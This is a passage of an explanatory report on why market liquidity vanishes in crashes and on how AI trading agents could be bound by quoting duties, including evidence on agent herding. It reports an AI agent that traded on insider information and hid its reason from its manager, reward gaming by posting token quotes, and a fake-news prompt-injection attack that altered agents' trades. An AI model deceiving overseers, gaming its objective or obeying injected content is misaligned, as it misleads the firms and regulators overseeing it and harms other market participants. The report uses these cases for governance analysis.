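Inventory risk makes a firm reluctant to buy. A limit on its capital can make it unable to. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, model traders who borrow against the assets they hold. The lender covers only part of the price, and the trader pays the rest, the margin, with its own money. The constraint covers all positions together:

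Σ_j m_j |x_j| ≤ W

Here x_j is the number of shares held or owed in asset j, m_j is the margin per share and W is the firm's capital.

A firm with €10 million of capital and a 10% margin requirement can hold at most €100 million of shares, and in this example it holds that much, spread equally over 14 stocks. If one stock falls by 2%, the firm loses about €0.14 million and has to sell €1.3 million of shares to get back within its limit. If all 14 fall by 2%, it loses €2 million. Its remaining €8 million supports €80 million of shares, but it still holds €98 million, so it has to sell €18 million. A firm with a modest reserve could avoid selling in the first case.

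Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe two spirals that can follow. In a loss spiral, forced sales push prices down, causing losses on the remaining shares. In a margin spiral, lenders see larger price swings and demand more margin. If the lender in the example raised its margin to 12.5%, the firm could keep only €64 million of shares and would have to sell €34 million. In October 1987, the margin on a stock index futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000.

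If lenders knew that a price had dropped only because buyers were temporarily scarce, they could accept a lower margin, since the price would probably recover. Margins make things worse when lenders can't tell a shortage of buyers from bad news.

In the model, liquidity also disappears from many assets at once, because a firm that is short of capital uses it where it earns the most per euro of margin. If one asset were still perfectly liquid, the firm would earn nothing by supporting it and would move its capital elsewhere. Liquidity therefore drops in every asset that depends on such firms, most of all in volatile ones with high margins. Brunnermeier and Pedersen add that market-making firms tend to own more shares than they owe, so they hit their limits mainly when markets fall.

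Banks also impose limits on themselves, often through value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. For 14 equal holdings, this figure is proportional to:

√(14 × (1 + 13ρ))

If the correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.8, value at risk rises by 78%. A firm using 60% of its limit would go to 107% without buying a share. It would have to sell something, and its market-making desk may be the quickest place to start because the desk's stocks are easy to trade.

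Obligated firms have shown signs of this constraint. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite a 2004 study by Coughenour and Saad, which found that stocks handled by the same New York specialist firm tended to become liquid or illiquid together, especially if the firm had little capital. This tendency weakened after specialist firms merged.

The speed of a fall helps show whether market makers withdraw because of outside lenders or because of their own internal limits. On September 3, 2013, LVMH and BNP each took about two minutes to fall to their lows, according to the appendix of Bellia and colleagues. Few lenders could have raised margins and collected the money in that time, but an automatic limit on a trading desk could have taken effect at once.

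### How illiquidity spreads between stocks

Market makers also use the prices of other assets to work out what a stock is worth. A dealer in one French bank's shares, for example, will watch other banks' share prices and the index. *Illiquidity Contagion and Liquidity Crashes* (Cespa and Foucault, 2014) shows how this can spread a shortage of liquidity from one asset to others.

Suppose the price of stock Y normally removes 80% of a dealer's uncertainty about stock X. If Y becomes illiquid, ordinary orders move its price more, so the price becomes a less accurate guide to what Y is worth. If it now removes only 40% of the uncertainty about X, the dealer's remaining uncertainty triples, from 20% to 60%. The dealer quotes X more cautiously, which makes the price of X noisier and less useful to dealers in Y. This loop can turn a small drop in the liquidity of one stock into a very large drop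 in the liquidity of both.

*Price and Liquidity Spillovers during Fire Sale Episodes* examines US mutual funds that had to sell shares. The shares they sold fell in price and later recovered, and the shares of similar companies did the same, by about a fifth as much. Liquidity worsened in the similar companies' shares too. Shared funding problems and market makers' hedging did not explain the pattern, so the most likely cause is learning from prices. Clancy, Dunne and Filiani found that shortages of liquidity also spread between Italian and Spanish government bonds (*Liquidity and tail-risk interdependencies in the euro area sovereign bond market*).

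The US market on August 24, 2015 illustrates what can happen when traders lose their reference prices. Exchanges halted many stocks soon after the opening, so nobody could be sure what funds holding those stocks were worth. At one point, the prices of two very similar S&P 500 funds, which normally move together, differed by $21. Buying the cheaper fund and selling the other should have brought an easy profit, but traders who might have done so stayed out of the market.

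If contagion is the cause, market makers should widen their spreads and quote smaller sizes in many stocks at once. Contagion gives a firm no particular reason to sell, since a dealer who has become less certain about a stock's value could be overestimating or underestimating it.

### Buyers who cannot see the selling

*Market opacity and fragility* (Cespa and Vives, 2026) focuses on the other investors who might help market makers provide liquidity, rather than on the market makers themselves, as most theories of vanishing liquidity do.

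In the model, a group of investors needs to sell to reduce its risk and spreads its sales over two rounds of trading. Dealers post quotes in both rounds. In the second, a new group arrives with its own trading needs. If the newcomers can see that the first group is selling, they buy because the price is temporarily low. If they can't see it, they trade only on their own needs and may sell at the same time as the first group.

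When the market is opaque, a feedback loop can develop. If the newcomers' orders start to move the price more, the first group faces a riskier second round and trades less. The dealers then have more capacity to take the newcomers' orders, so the newcomers trade more and move the price further. If dealers are cautious, assets are volatile and investors badly need to trade, the market can have both a liquid and an illiquid equilibrium, and a small shock can move it from one to the other. In the illiquid state, the investors who pay the most to trade also trade the most.

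Bellia and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work for the idea that opacity makes market makers fear private information. In the 2026 version, nobody has private information about the asset's value, but some traders can't see the order flow. An earlier draft, Cespa and Vives (2023), gives a different reason for dealers to sell into a fall. Dealers know the first group will sell again in the second round, so they sell some shares alongside it in the first round. They do this even when the market is fully transparent.

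The model has only one asset, so it doesn't predict that market makers will treat one falling stock differently from many. It fits better with the Paris finding that slow traders bought much more when heavy selling did not become an extreme fall, because slow traders are the investors whose view of the order flow matters in the model.

### Selling ahead of others

A firm may also sell to profit from someone else's distress, which Brunnermeier and Pedersen called predatory trading in a separate 2005 paper. Traders who learn that somebody has to sell will sell first, wait for the forced sales to push the price down, and then buy back.

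The order book from the first section shows how this could pay. The market maker learns that an investor has to sell 600 shares. It cancels its bid and sells 300 shares first, 200 at $100.00 and 100 at $99.98, for $29,998. The investor then sells 300 shares at $99.95, which uses up the bids at that price. The market maker bids $99.91, one cent above the next waiting order, and buys the investor's last 300 shares for $29,973. It ends up with as many shares as before and $25 more. The investor receives $59,958, which is $40 less than if the market maker had kept its original bid.

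Liyan Yang and Haoxiang Zhu described a related strategy, back-running, in a 2020 paper. A back-runner studies past orders for signs that a well-informed investor is selling, and then sells too. It profits from the lasting drop in the price, whereas a predator needs the price to overshoot and has to buy back before it recovers.

Both strategies could be more attractive in a market-wide fall. An institution in trouble often sells many stocks at once, which makes its selling easier to recognise, and other firms have less capital to buy against the predator.

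Second-by-second evidence gives little support to back-running. Sokolov averaged what high-frequency traders on Nasdaq did after the sharpest second of each extreme price movement. Prices kept moving the same way for several more seconds, long enough for a fast program to switch sides, but the firms as a group did not switch. The average includes single-stock movements, in which the firms mostly traded against the price movement, so it could hide back-running when many stocks moved.

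### Waiting for a better price

A market maker might step aside early in a fall because it has reached its limits, or because it plans to buy later at a lower price. *Strategic Liquidity Provision and Extreme Volatility Spikes* (Brogaard, Sokolov and Zhang, 2025) tests these explanations against each other. If market makers have reached their limits, they will keep cancelling orders during an extreme price movement, which will stop only when the sellers have finished. If they are waiting for a lower price, they will return near the end and stop the movement themselves.

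Quantpedia, a website that catalogues trading research, quotes a 2020 draft of the study. The researchers used records of every order placed, changed or cancelled on Nasdaq, and picked out the most extreme 0.01% of ten-second price changes. Liquidity providers cut back their orders at the start of these moves and placed more towards the end, as the waiting theory predicts. They made money when prices later reversed.

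Waiting may even help the market. The draft cites a 2007 model by Pierre-Olivier Weill in which firms that hold back at first still have capital when the selling is worst. But these results describe a typical movement on Nasdaq. A strategy that works in one stock may fail when the firm would have to step into 14 stocks at once.

### What the Paris trades can separate

Late in the market-wide falls, the bank market makers sold with market orders, and this is the most useful clue. Contagion and waiting can both explain why a firm would cancel its own bids, but neither explains why it would sell to other traders' bids. If the banks had been waiting, they should also have been coming back to buy by then. The slow traders fit the waiting theory better, because they bought more as prices dropped.

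Predatory trading would require the banks to buy back around the low or soon after it. During the recovery, the bank market makers' market orders still leaned towards selling (a coefficient of −0.078, significant at the 1% level), and their overall trading was close to neutral. The recovery period after a two-minute fall lasted only six minutes, so they may have bought back later. The behaviour of the banks' own-account traders fits predatory trading a little better, because they sold early and bought through waiting orders during the recovery. However, their total buying in that period was not reliably different from zero.

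Adverse selection, back-running, inventory risk and firm-wide limits would all lead market makers to sell late, and Bellia and colleagues cannot fully separate these explanations. They favour adverse selection and back-running, arguing that the market makers correctly judged that the early selling in market-wide falls was informed and sold too. They add that the firms may also have been unable to take on more risk.

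Their own price data suggest that information doesn't fully explain the difference. A larger share of the drop lasted in single-stock falls, so more of the selling seems to have reflected real news in those falls, yet the banks kept buying. The information theory still has some support, because the lasting drop was slightly bigger in absolute terms in market-wide falls, and market makers had to act before they knew how much of it would last.

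Firm-wide limits would explain why several parts of the banks sold in the market-wide falls, while the specialist high-frequency firms, which usually hold little inventory, changed their behaviour much less. A shared opinion about the market could also explain this, but a shared limit is at least as plausible.

Inventory built up during the fall is a less likely cause, because the bank market makers as a group bought little in the early stage. They could still have been selling shares they already owned. The study doesn't show what the firms held when each fall began or whether they had hedged with futures. Those facts would best distinguish a firm protecting its capital from one acting on information.

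### How sensible decisions push prices too low

Each firm weighs its own profit against its own risk. It has no reason to count the losses its sales cause other market makers, even though those losses may push them over their limits too.

The sales can also mislead other traders. In the Glosten–Milgrom example, the probability of bad news stood at 50% after 13 other stocks began to fall, and the stock was worth $99.00 on average. Suppose five market makers each send one sell order only because they have reached a risk limit. Other traders can't see who sent the orders, so they treat them as ordinary sales. Each order multiplies the odds of bad news by 0.65/0.50, or 1.3. After five, the probability is 79% and the price has dropped 58 cents to $98.42, although nobody has learned anything about the company.

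Traders who knew that risk limits cause a lot of selling in market-wide falls would react less strongly to it. They would still react somewhat, because they can't tell which sales are due to risk limits and which are due to bad news. The price recovers when traders realise that bad news didn't cause the sales, or when investors with spare capital decide that the shares are cheap.

A low price should attract market makers as well, and in quiet conditions it does. In a market-wide fall, the risk of buying depends on how many others are buying. Net selling in Paris averaged about €1.3 million per fall, so 14 falls at once would leave about €18 million of shares to absorb. Five market makers sharing that equally would take about €3.6 million each. If four left and no other investors stepped in, the fifth would face the full €18 million. A firm that expects the others to leave therefore has good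 reason to leave first, even if it thinks the shares are worth more than their price.

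## Which AI systems make markets today, and how is a duty written into them?

As of late 2026, market-making firms mostly use machine learning to predict prices, and conventional code turns the predictions into quotes. They make less use of reinforcement learning, which adjusts settings within that code. No language-model agent appears to be quoting under a formal duty. A firm could write such a duty into an agent's order-sending code, training reward or prompt. Each method can fail, and even an agent that fully complies can be absent for an entire crash.

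### Price prediction

XTX Markets (2026), an algorithmic trading firm, says it uses machine learning to forecast the prices of more than 50,000 instruments. Optiver's *What we do* describes deep learning on order-book data at high-frequency horizons. Flow Traders, a registered market maker, traded €6.7 trillion of assets in 2025 and launched a deep learning programme that year to improve its short- and medium-term trading signals, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

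These predictions pass through other software before they reach the market. For the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), officials spoke to hedge funds and to firms that trade with their own money. Most built their models in-house, and no technique generally beat the rest. Firms that used neural networks mostly placed them inside rules-based systems with a human in the loop. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by FMSB, a standards body whose members are financial firms, likewise found that AI most often supplies inputs such as price forecasts and liquidity estimates. FMSB's members know their systems well, but they have an interest in reassuring regulators.

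A learned model might now estimate price momentum and the effect of news in Poser's formula for the spread, while people still write the function that turns those estimates into a quote. The model can still determine when a firm withdraws, even if it has no authority to make that decision. For example, a programmer might write a rule that cancels the bid whenever the model forecasts a price drop of more than 0.2% in the next minute.

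Better forecasts could also keep firms in the market. The AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, argues in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that such forecasts reduce adverse selection, so market makers can quote narrower spreads and stay active in volatile periods when a human trader might have stepped back. This argument applies less to the capital and risk limits that probably mattered in Paris.

### Reinforcement learning

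Researchers have trained complete market makers with reinforcement learning, but firms seem to use the method more narrowly. The trade publication A-Team Insight describes systems with three layers. The bottom layer is fast, predictable code that makes the market-making decisions. The middle layer uses reinforcement learning to refine that code's parameters, timing and choice of venue. The top layer is a language-model assistant that points out risks and recommends actions to human traders.

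FMSB gives a similar illustrative example from foreign exchange, in which a dealer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the prices it offers clients. Separate code checks every trade against limits on price, size and position. In another illustrative example, two firms let learning agents set their own spreads, sizes and quotes in corporate bonds with little human input. FMSB says that no market-facing AI currently operates with full autonomy.

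The Bank of England found that firms were experimenting with neural networks that could trade with minimal human involvement. These networks have to learn when and how much to trade and how to respond to other traders, which takes far more data than learning to predict a price. They may also behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike their training data.

### Language-model agents

Many financial firms use language models, but for work other than making markets. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of capital-markets firms had generative AI in production. Flow Traders is building language-model agents to automate workflows in trading, finance and operations, but doesn't describe them as setting quotes. One obstacle is speed. In FMSB's foreign-exchange example, a language model turns news into a trading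 signal but stays several steps away from the market because it is too slow.

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, *Agents of change*, 2026). She based this on FMSB's review, so the two accounts are not independent. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had already asked for more work on agents in financial markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

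Research on AI trading agents has moved faster than their deployment. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) covers 185 studies, 80 of which tested systems that produced actual trading decisions in historical data, simulations or live markets. Only 47 of the 80 reported explicit transaction costs. Leaving these out would be a serious flaw in a test of a market maker, whose margins are thin. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that some agents now trade real money in public competitions. These agents can stay out of the market whenever they like, so their results reveal little about how an agent would behave under a duty to quote.

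Crypto exchanges are a likely place for language-model market makers to appear first. Bots already trade there, and Alex Svanevik, who runs the analytics company Nansen, expects that by 2028 people will normally place their trades through agents (Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*), though that is different from making a market. Someone may already be running a language model that posts quotes on a crypto exchange or a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events, but operators have little reason to publish how their programs work, and a voluntary market maker would have no duty to quote.

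Practitioners disagree about how soon AI agents could replace human traders. Human traders told Risk.net in November 2026 that agentic traders were "a long way off", citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). These traders' own jobs are at stake, and relationships matter much less in an anonymous order book than in trades arranged by phone. Some of their managers sound keener on agents. One asks in another Risk.net article, *AI could shrink trader roles*, whether a firm might soon prefer eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager to ten traders.

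### A limit in the order-sending code

Trading firms already check orders with code that runs outside the AI. FMSB's examples include price collars, maximum order sizes, and limits on positions and losses. An agent can't learn to bypass such a check because it doesn't control the code.

These checks block orders, but a duty to quote requires the firm to send them. The firm therefore has to add a fallback program that posts a bid and an offer whenever the agent has none in the book. The program could instead count the minutes the agent is absent and step in only when the allowance runs out.

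Programmers have little reason to make a fallback do more than the agreement requires. For a large New York stock, that could be a bid for 100 shares at 8% below the best price. The agent can also still place other orders. If the fallback buys 100 shares while the agent sells 10,000 with market orders, the firm has kept its quote in place but made the fall worse.

The fallback can also conflict with the firm's other hard limits. Suppose a desk must cancel all its orders once it has lost €50,000 in a day. When a fall takes it past that point, the fallback requires a bid and the loss limit forbids one, so the firm has to decide in advance which prevails. Most firms would choose the loss limit, since breaking it could threaten the business and missing a few minutes of quoting would not. The desk would then stop meeting its duty to quote once a market-wide fall had caused large enough losses.

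### A penalty in the training reward

A designer can instead make absence costly during training. In its simplest form, the reward is:

R = profit − λ × A

Here A is the number of minutes without a valid quote on both sides, and λ is the penalty per minute. An agent that maximises R will quote whenever it expects to lose less than λ per minute by doing so, and will accept the penalty and withdraw when it expects to lose more.

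The Paris data suggest roughly how high the penalty would have to be. The banks' average loss of €2,800 in a single-stock fall, spread over 9.5 minutes, comes to about €295 a minute. A penalty of €200 a minute would keep an agent in the market on most bad trading days, but not through a fall that cost it €295 a minute. That figure is the banks' combined loss, so one firm would typically lose less in an average fall, though it could lose far more in a severe one.

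Raising λ to €10,000 would make the agent quote almost always, but it would then learn to post the least costly quote that still counted as quoting. If the reward ignored price and size, that could be a tiny bid far below the market. The AFM calls this specification gaming, and gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to win a boat race. The agent circled the course collecting bonus points instead of finishing, because its reward was based on those points.

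Extreme falls are also too rare for an agent to learn much from them. The Paris stocks averaged four each in a year, lasting about 38 minutes in total out of roughly 130,000 minutes of trading. An agent could behave badly in all 38 minutes and hardly reduce its average reward. Designers can add simulated crashes to the training data, but the agent then learns to keep quoting in crashes like the simulated ones.

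The AFM warns that harmful behaviour may survive even when designers include constraints in the objective, and that retraining can weaken those constraints. It wants firms to be able to show that their constraints still work after deployment and after each retraining. Breeden raised the possibility of building public policy goals into agents' objectives. For a market maker, that would mean choosing λ, and a firm that chose it alone would have a strong incentive to keep it low.

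### An instruction in the prompt

A language-model agent can receive its duty in words, such as "keep a bid and an offer in the book for 95% of the session, and limit losses." This is the easiest method to set up but the least dependable. In a crash, the two instructions conflict, and the model has to choose which to prioritize. Other software would also have to give it an accurate running total of the time it has spent without both quotes in the book.

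An instruction that worked in testing may not work the same way later. Ren and colleagues report that language-model agents don't reliably repeat a decision when given identical inputs. Vendors also update the models they host, so a firm may be running a different version from the one it tested.

Outsiders can also influence what a trading agent does. Ren and colleagues describe an attack called AutoRedTrader, in which 69% of the fake news items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed its trade. In another experiment, a rival shifted an agent's prices by changing how market data was presented, without altering any numbers. A trader who wanted a market maker to cancel its bids could try the same methods, for example by planting a false report that the exchange had suspended quoting duties.

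### How an agent would spend 25 minutes of absence

Suppose a firm has solved these problems, and its agent never breaks the 95% rule. The agent works a session of 510 minutes, as in Paris, so it may be away for 25 whole minutes. One day consists of:

- 470 calm minutes, in each of which quoting earns €10;
- 30 choppy minutes, in each of which quoting loses €20;
- 10 crash minutes, in each of which quoting loses €300.

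An agent that quotes all day makes €4,700 in the calm minutes, loses €600 in the choppy ones and loses €3,000 in the crash, for a profit of €1,100. It could earn more by not quoting in the minutes that lose money, but it has to predict which ones those are. The table compares three agents that differ only in how well they forecast.

| Forecasting ability | Calm minutes missed | Choppy minutes missed | Crash minutes missed | Time present | Profit |
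|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | €1,100 |
| Moderate | 10 | 9 | 6 | 95.1% | €2,980 |
| Perfect | 0 | 15 | 10 | 95.1% | €4,400 |

The agent with no forecasting ability can't tell one minute from another. It earns about €2 in the average minute, so it never leaves, and sellers can trade with it throughout the crash. The moderate forecaster wastes some of its allowed absence on false alarms but is away for six of the ten crash minutes. The perfect forecaster is away for all ten and uses the rest of its allowance on choppy minutes.

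All three agents comply. An exchange that checked only how long each agent was present would see no difference between the second and third, although one left a bid in place for four minutes of the crash and the other had no bid at any point in it. Both agents were only maximising profit, and nobody had to program them to abandon sellers in a crash.

A real agent has to decide minute by minute whether to use its allowance or save it. Let V(a, n) be the most it can expect to earn in the next n minutes with a minutes of allowance left. If quoting in the current minute has an expected cost of c, and n minutes remain after it, the agent should leave when:

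c > V(a, n) − V(a − 1, n)

The right-hand side is the value of saving one minute of absence for later. On a quiet morning, that saved minute may be worth more than avoiding a €20 loss, so the agent stays. When a crash begins and the expected loss jumps to €300, leaving is usually the better choice. Reinforcement learning can find this policy by trial and error, without being given the formula.

The example also bears on the AFM's argument about better forecasts. If a more accurate model helped the agent price its bids so that a crash minute cost only €15, quoting in the crash would cost less than quoting in the choppy periods. The agent would then use its 25 minutes on the choppy periods and quote throughout the crash. Better forecasting can therefore help sellers if it reduces the cost of quoting in a crash, but a forecast that only warns the agent of a coming crash helps it leave.

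### Do trading agents keep rules that cost them money?

An early experiment suggests that an instruction may not be enough to make an AI agent follow a rule. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio. The model was told that the company's management disapproved of insider trading, but it was under pressure to improve its results. When it received a tip about an unannounced merger, it usually bought the shares and then usually hid the real reason from its manager. GPT-4 is now several generations old. The rule was also a ban, which an agent can obey by doing nothing, whereas a quoting duty requires it to keep trading even when it expects to lose money.

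More recent tests have examined a different kind of rule, that a model should ignore what it knows about later events. In one that Ren and colleagues describe, researchers asked a model to identify risks from company earnings calls held in 2019. It named COVID-19, even when told to disregard later knowledge. In HindsightBench, researchers showed, hid or changed the dates on monthly economic data, and all six 2026 models they tested gave signs of knowing what came next. The models may have been unable, rather than unwilling, to ignore what they knew, but a firm relying on the instruction would have been misled either way.

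These results also make it harder to test a quoting duty on past crashes. A language model that has memorized how prices rebounded after a fall may keep buying through it, which would make the model look more dependable than it would be in a new crash. The effect on trading performance can be large. According to Ren and colleagues, *Profit Mirage* found that the Sharpe ratios of language-model trading agents, which measure return relative to risk, fell by 51% to 62% once the test period went beyond the models' training data.

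These experiments give good reason not to rely on a prompt as the only safeguard. But none of them made an agent pay to stay in the market, so they can't show how often an agent would abandon a quoting duty, or at what cost.

### Who answers for the agent's quotes

The trading firm is responsible for meeting the duty, because it signed the agreement with the exchange and software can't be a party to a contract. The AFM says that firms remain fully accountable for what their systems do, however complex the technology. EU rules on algorithmic trading require a firm to test its algorithms before use, monitor them in real time and keep records. As Ren and colleagues report, ESMA also holds the firm fully responsible for algorithms it gets from someone else, so buying an agent from a vendor doesn't transfer the duty.

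Named people within the firm should be responsible for its agents. FMSB recommends that every agent have one owner for its code and another for its business use and risks. In the UK, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime lets regulators hold individuals to account for conduct in their area.

AI vendors are harder to regulate. The UK has created powers to supervise outside companies whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the Bank of England has said that AI providers might one day qualify. In April 2026, the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that these powers were "sitting unused", while a minister said the government expected to choose the first companies that year (The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026)). The powers concern suppliers' resilience and would not make a vendor liable if its system failed to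 post a bid.

Some rules were also written for simpler systems. US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026, and Ren and colleagues note that the new version does not cover generative or agentic AI. Breeden doubts that a person can realistically check everything an agent does, and suggests that accountability rules may need to be more sophisticated.

Making a firm clearly responsible for its trading agent has little effect if the firm has broken no rule. The perfect forecaster in the example was present for 95.1% of the day, so its owner would have complied with an agreement like the one in Paris. New York's broader duty to help keep trading orderly gives the exchange more room to ask why the agent stopped buying.

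The firm might struggle to answer. A language model can produce a fluent explanation of its decision, but the explanation may not match what caused the decision. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a decision. The AFM proposes that firms keep records of model versions, retraining, human interventions and changes to the objective. With those records, an investigator could at least check whether someone had lowered the penalty for absence before the crash.

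## Do AI trading agents act alike?

Trading agents built on language models act alike much more than they would by chance, even when rival companies make the models. Whether this harms a market depends largely on what the agents share. Agents with accurate information about an asset's value bring its price closer to that value, but agents that share a false report, or a rule to sell after the same loss, can crash a simulated market in minutes. Nearly all the agents in these experiments were investors, and none had a duty to quote prices.

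### Four sources of similarity

Agents can act alike because they run on the same model. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 language-model agents simulated accounts of $100,000 each and let them trade at live prices for seven trading days. All 50 agents that ran on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC. Ten of the 50 had no contact with other agents, and five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second. With the same instructions and tools, only five of ten isolated agents on a DeepSeek model and two of ten on Grok bought the stock, so the model seems to have made the difference.

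Shared data can also make agents act alike. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose software showed them the three crypto futures that had risen most. The agents picked the third-ranked future 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was similar but not on the list.

A shared objective can also make AI trading agents act alike. In the theoretical paper *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026), agents all buy after a price rise and sell after a fall if they earn a large enough bonus for following the latest price move.

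Agents may also follow the same risk rules. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated agents with a 3% stop-loss, a rule that automatically sells a holding once it has lost that much. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half because the first sales triggered other agents' stop-losses. Xia and colleagues had earlier listed simultaneous stop-losses as a plausible danger.

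Using models from several companies removes only part of the similarity between agents. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) separates the similarity that comes from sharing a model from the similarity that comes from sharing circumstances. If each accounted for 40% of the variation in agents' orders, and chance for the other 20%, the orders of two agents on the same model would have a correlation of 0.8, and those of two agents on unrelated models would still have a correlation of 0.4. In the paper's simulated market, the main shared circumstance was that agents started with identical portfolios, so they ran out of cash or reached their holding limits at about the same time.

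### Measuring similarity

The simplest measure is the correlation between two agents' orders or positions over many decisions. It is 1 if they always move together and 0 if their decisions are unrelated. If N agents have an average correlation of ρ, their combined order is only as steady as that of a smaller number of independent agents:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If the mistakes of any two agents have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred agents together are about as accurate as two independent ones, and a thousand are no better. Adding agents cancels out their individual mistakes but not the ones they share.

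Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny devised another measure of herding in 1992 to study fund managers. It is the gap between the share of a stock's traders who buy it and the usual share of buyers, minus the average gap that chance would produce. If eight of the ten agents trading a stock buy it, and half of traders usually buy, the gap is 30 percentage points. If each agent chose by coin toss, the average gap would be 12 points, so the herding measure is 18 points.

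Neither measure shows why agents agree. Suppose a stock trades at $100, and the company's accounts show it is worth $120. Ten agents that read the accounts separately will all buy, and will stop when the price reaches $120. If nine of them instead copy the first, they might keep buying above $120, and if the first misreads the accounts, all ten will be wrong. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve paper, uses "herding" only for traders who ignore their own information to follow the market, and "spurious herding" for traders whose private information happens to coincide.

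To set aside agreement about value, Ross and colleagues fit a line to each model's orders:

order = constant + λ × (value − price) + remainder

Here λ measures how strongly the model trades on a gap between value and price. The researchers then correlate the remainders of different models. A shared remainder is similarity that the gap can't explain. It isn't necessarily a mistake, since it can include a sensible reaction to volatility or to analysts' opinions.

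### Less copying than among people

The Federal Reserve experiment repeated a 2009 study of 32 finance professionals in London. Traders took turns to buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100, or to do nothing. Each trader saw the price, all earlier trades and a private signal that indicated the right value 70% of the time. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro.

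The models followed their private signals in 61% of decisions in one version of the game and 97% in another, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. People traded in one direction regardless of their signal in about 20% of decisions. The models did so in 0% to 9%, and when they did, they always traded against the crowd.

The models avoided following the crowd mainly because they ignored what earlier traders had done. In one round, a run of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52. An agent with a bad signal calculated that the asset still had a 30% chance of being worth 100, valued it at 30 and bought. It gave no weight to the earlier sales, even though those sellers probably had bad signals too. In the second version of the game, following the crowd would have been more profitable in over a third of decisions, but no agent did so. When Hansen and Lee told the models when following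 others would be profitable, they did so only some of the time. A firm that tunes an agent for profit might also teach it to follow the crowd when that is profitable.

This experiment can't show whether agents with the same information would act differently, because each agent had its own signal. If ten agents trust their own information and all read the same news, they will trade the same way without copying anyone. Hansen and Lee say they did not focus on the effects of many firms relying on the same model. The models they tested are also several generations old.

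Other evidence suggests that language models can copy each other less than people do and still act more alike. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that the models' trading strategies varied less than people's and relied more on an asset's underlying value. Large price bubbles, which are common in experiments with people, did not appear.

Fayaz and colleagues let some groups of agents communicate and kept other agents isolated, so they could separate copying from common inputs. They measured how much of two accounts' money was in the same investments, excluding an S&P 500 index fund. The average overlap was 14% among isolated DeepSeek agents and 30% to 40% in the four groups that could share messages or notes. For Grok, it was 8% in isolation and 20% to 44% in the groups with message boards. For Opus, it was 18% in isolation, slightly more than in two of the groups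 that communicated. Each combination of model and channel had only one group of ten agents, so some of these differences could be due to chance events within a group.

The agents also started work in a shuffled order each morning, so only some of them could read another agent's new post before trading. Reading the post made an agent about 7 percentage points more likely to repeat a phrase from it, but had no detectable effect on that morning's trades. Trading rules did spread through the groups, but this took one to four trading days. A market-wide fall can be over in ten minutes, so shared inputs seem a more likely cause of simultaneous selling than messages between agents.

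### Rival models with similar habits

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between price and value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario and compared the residuals for all 21 pairs of models. The results imply an average correlation of about 0.48, so even a large number of such models would be equivalent to only about two independent traders.

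Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders. Capability and whether the models came from the same company together accounted for 48% to 58% of the differences between pairs, depending on the benchmark. Coming from the same company made no significant difference by itself. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers doesn't address the main cause of similarity.

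That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Each model appears in six pairs, so there are far fewer than 21 independent observations. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, and random variation lowers the measured correlation even between models with the same tendencies. Averaging five answers only partly corrects for this. The higher correlation between more capable models could therefore be partly due to more consistent answers.

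Three AI models almost always agreed in the live stock recommendations recorded in *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026). Between February and November 2026, Zhang collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies. When all three models made a call on the same stock, they all recommended buying 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a month in which the Nasdaq-100 index had fallen. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. A majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model.

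The high correlation follows almost automatically from the constant buying, since three models that always recommend buying will be right and wrong on the same days. Zhang also didn't count "hold" as a call, so the comparison covers only the 189 cases in which all three models recommended buying or selling. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5% of all its calls and Claude in 1.8%, so the models differed more than the unanimous cases suggest.

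In these cases, the models all tended to buy, even after a fall. Agents that act alike could therefore all support a falling price, if they had the money and their risk rules allowed it. But a recommendation to own a stock for a month is weak evidence that an agent would buy it during a ten-minute plunge.

Similarity can also be harmful when success depends on being different. In the minority game, players repeatedly choose between two options, and those who pick the less popular one win. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) put language models in games of 11 players. The choices of agents on the most advanced models had correlations of 0.22 to 0.25 with each other, compared with 0.00 to 0.02 for the other agents. Compared with a game with no advanced agents, having one slightly reduced the swings in how many players chose each option, but having six increased the variance of those swings by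 60%.

### Where models differ

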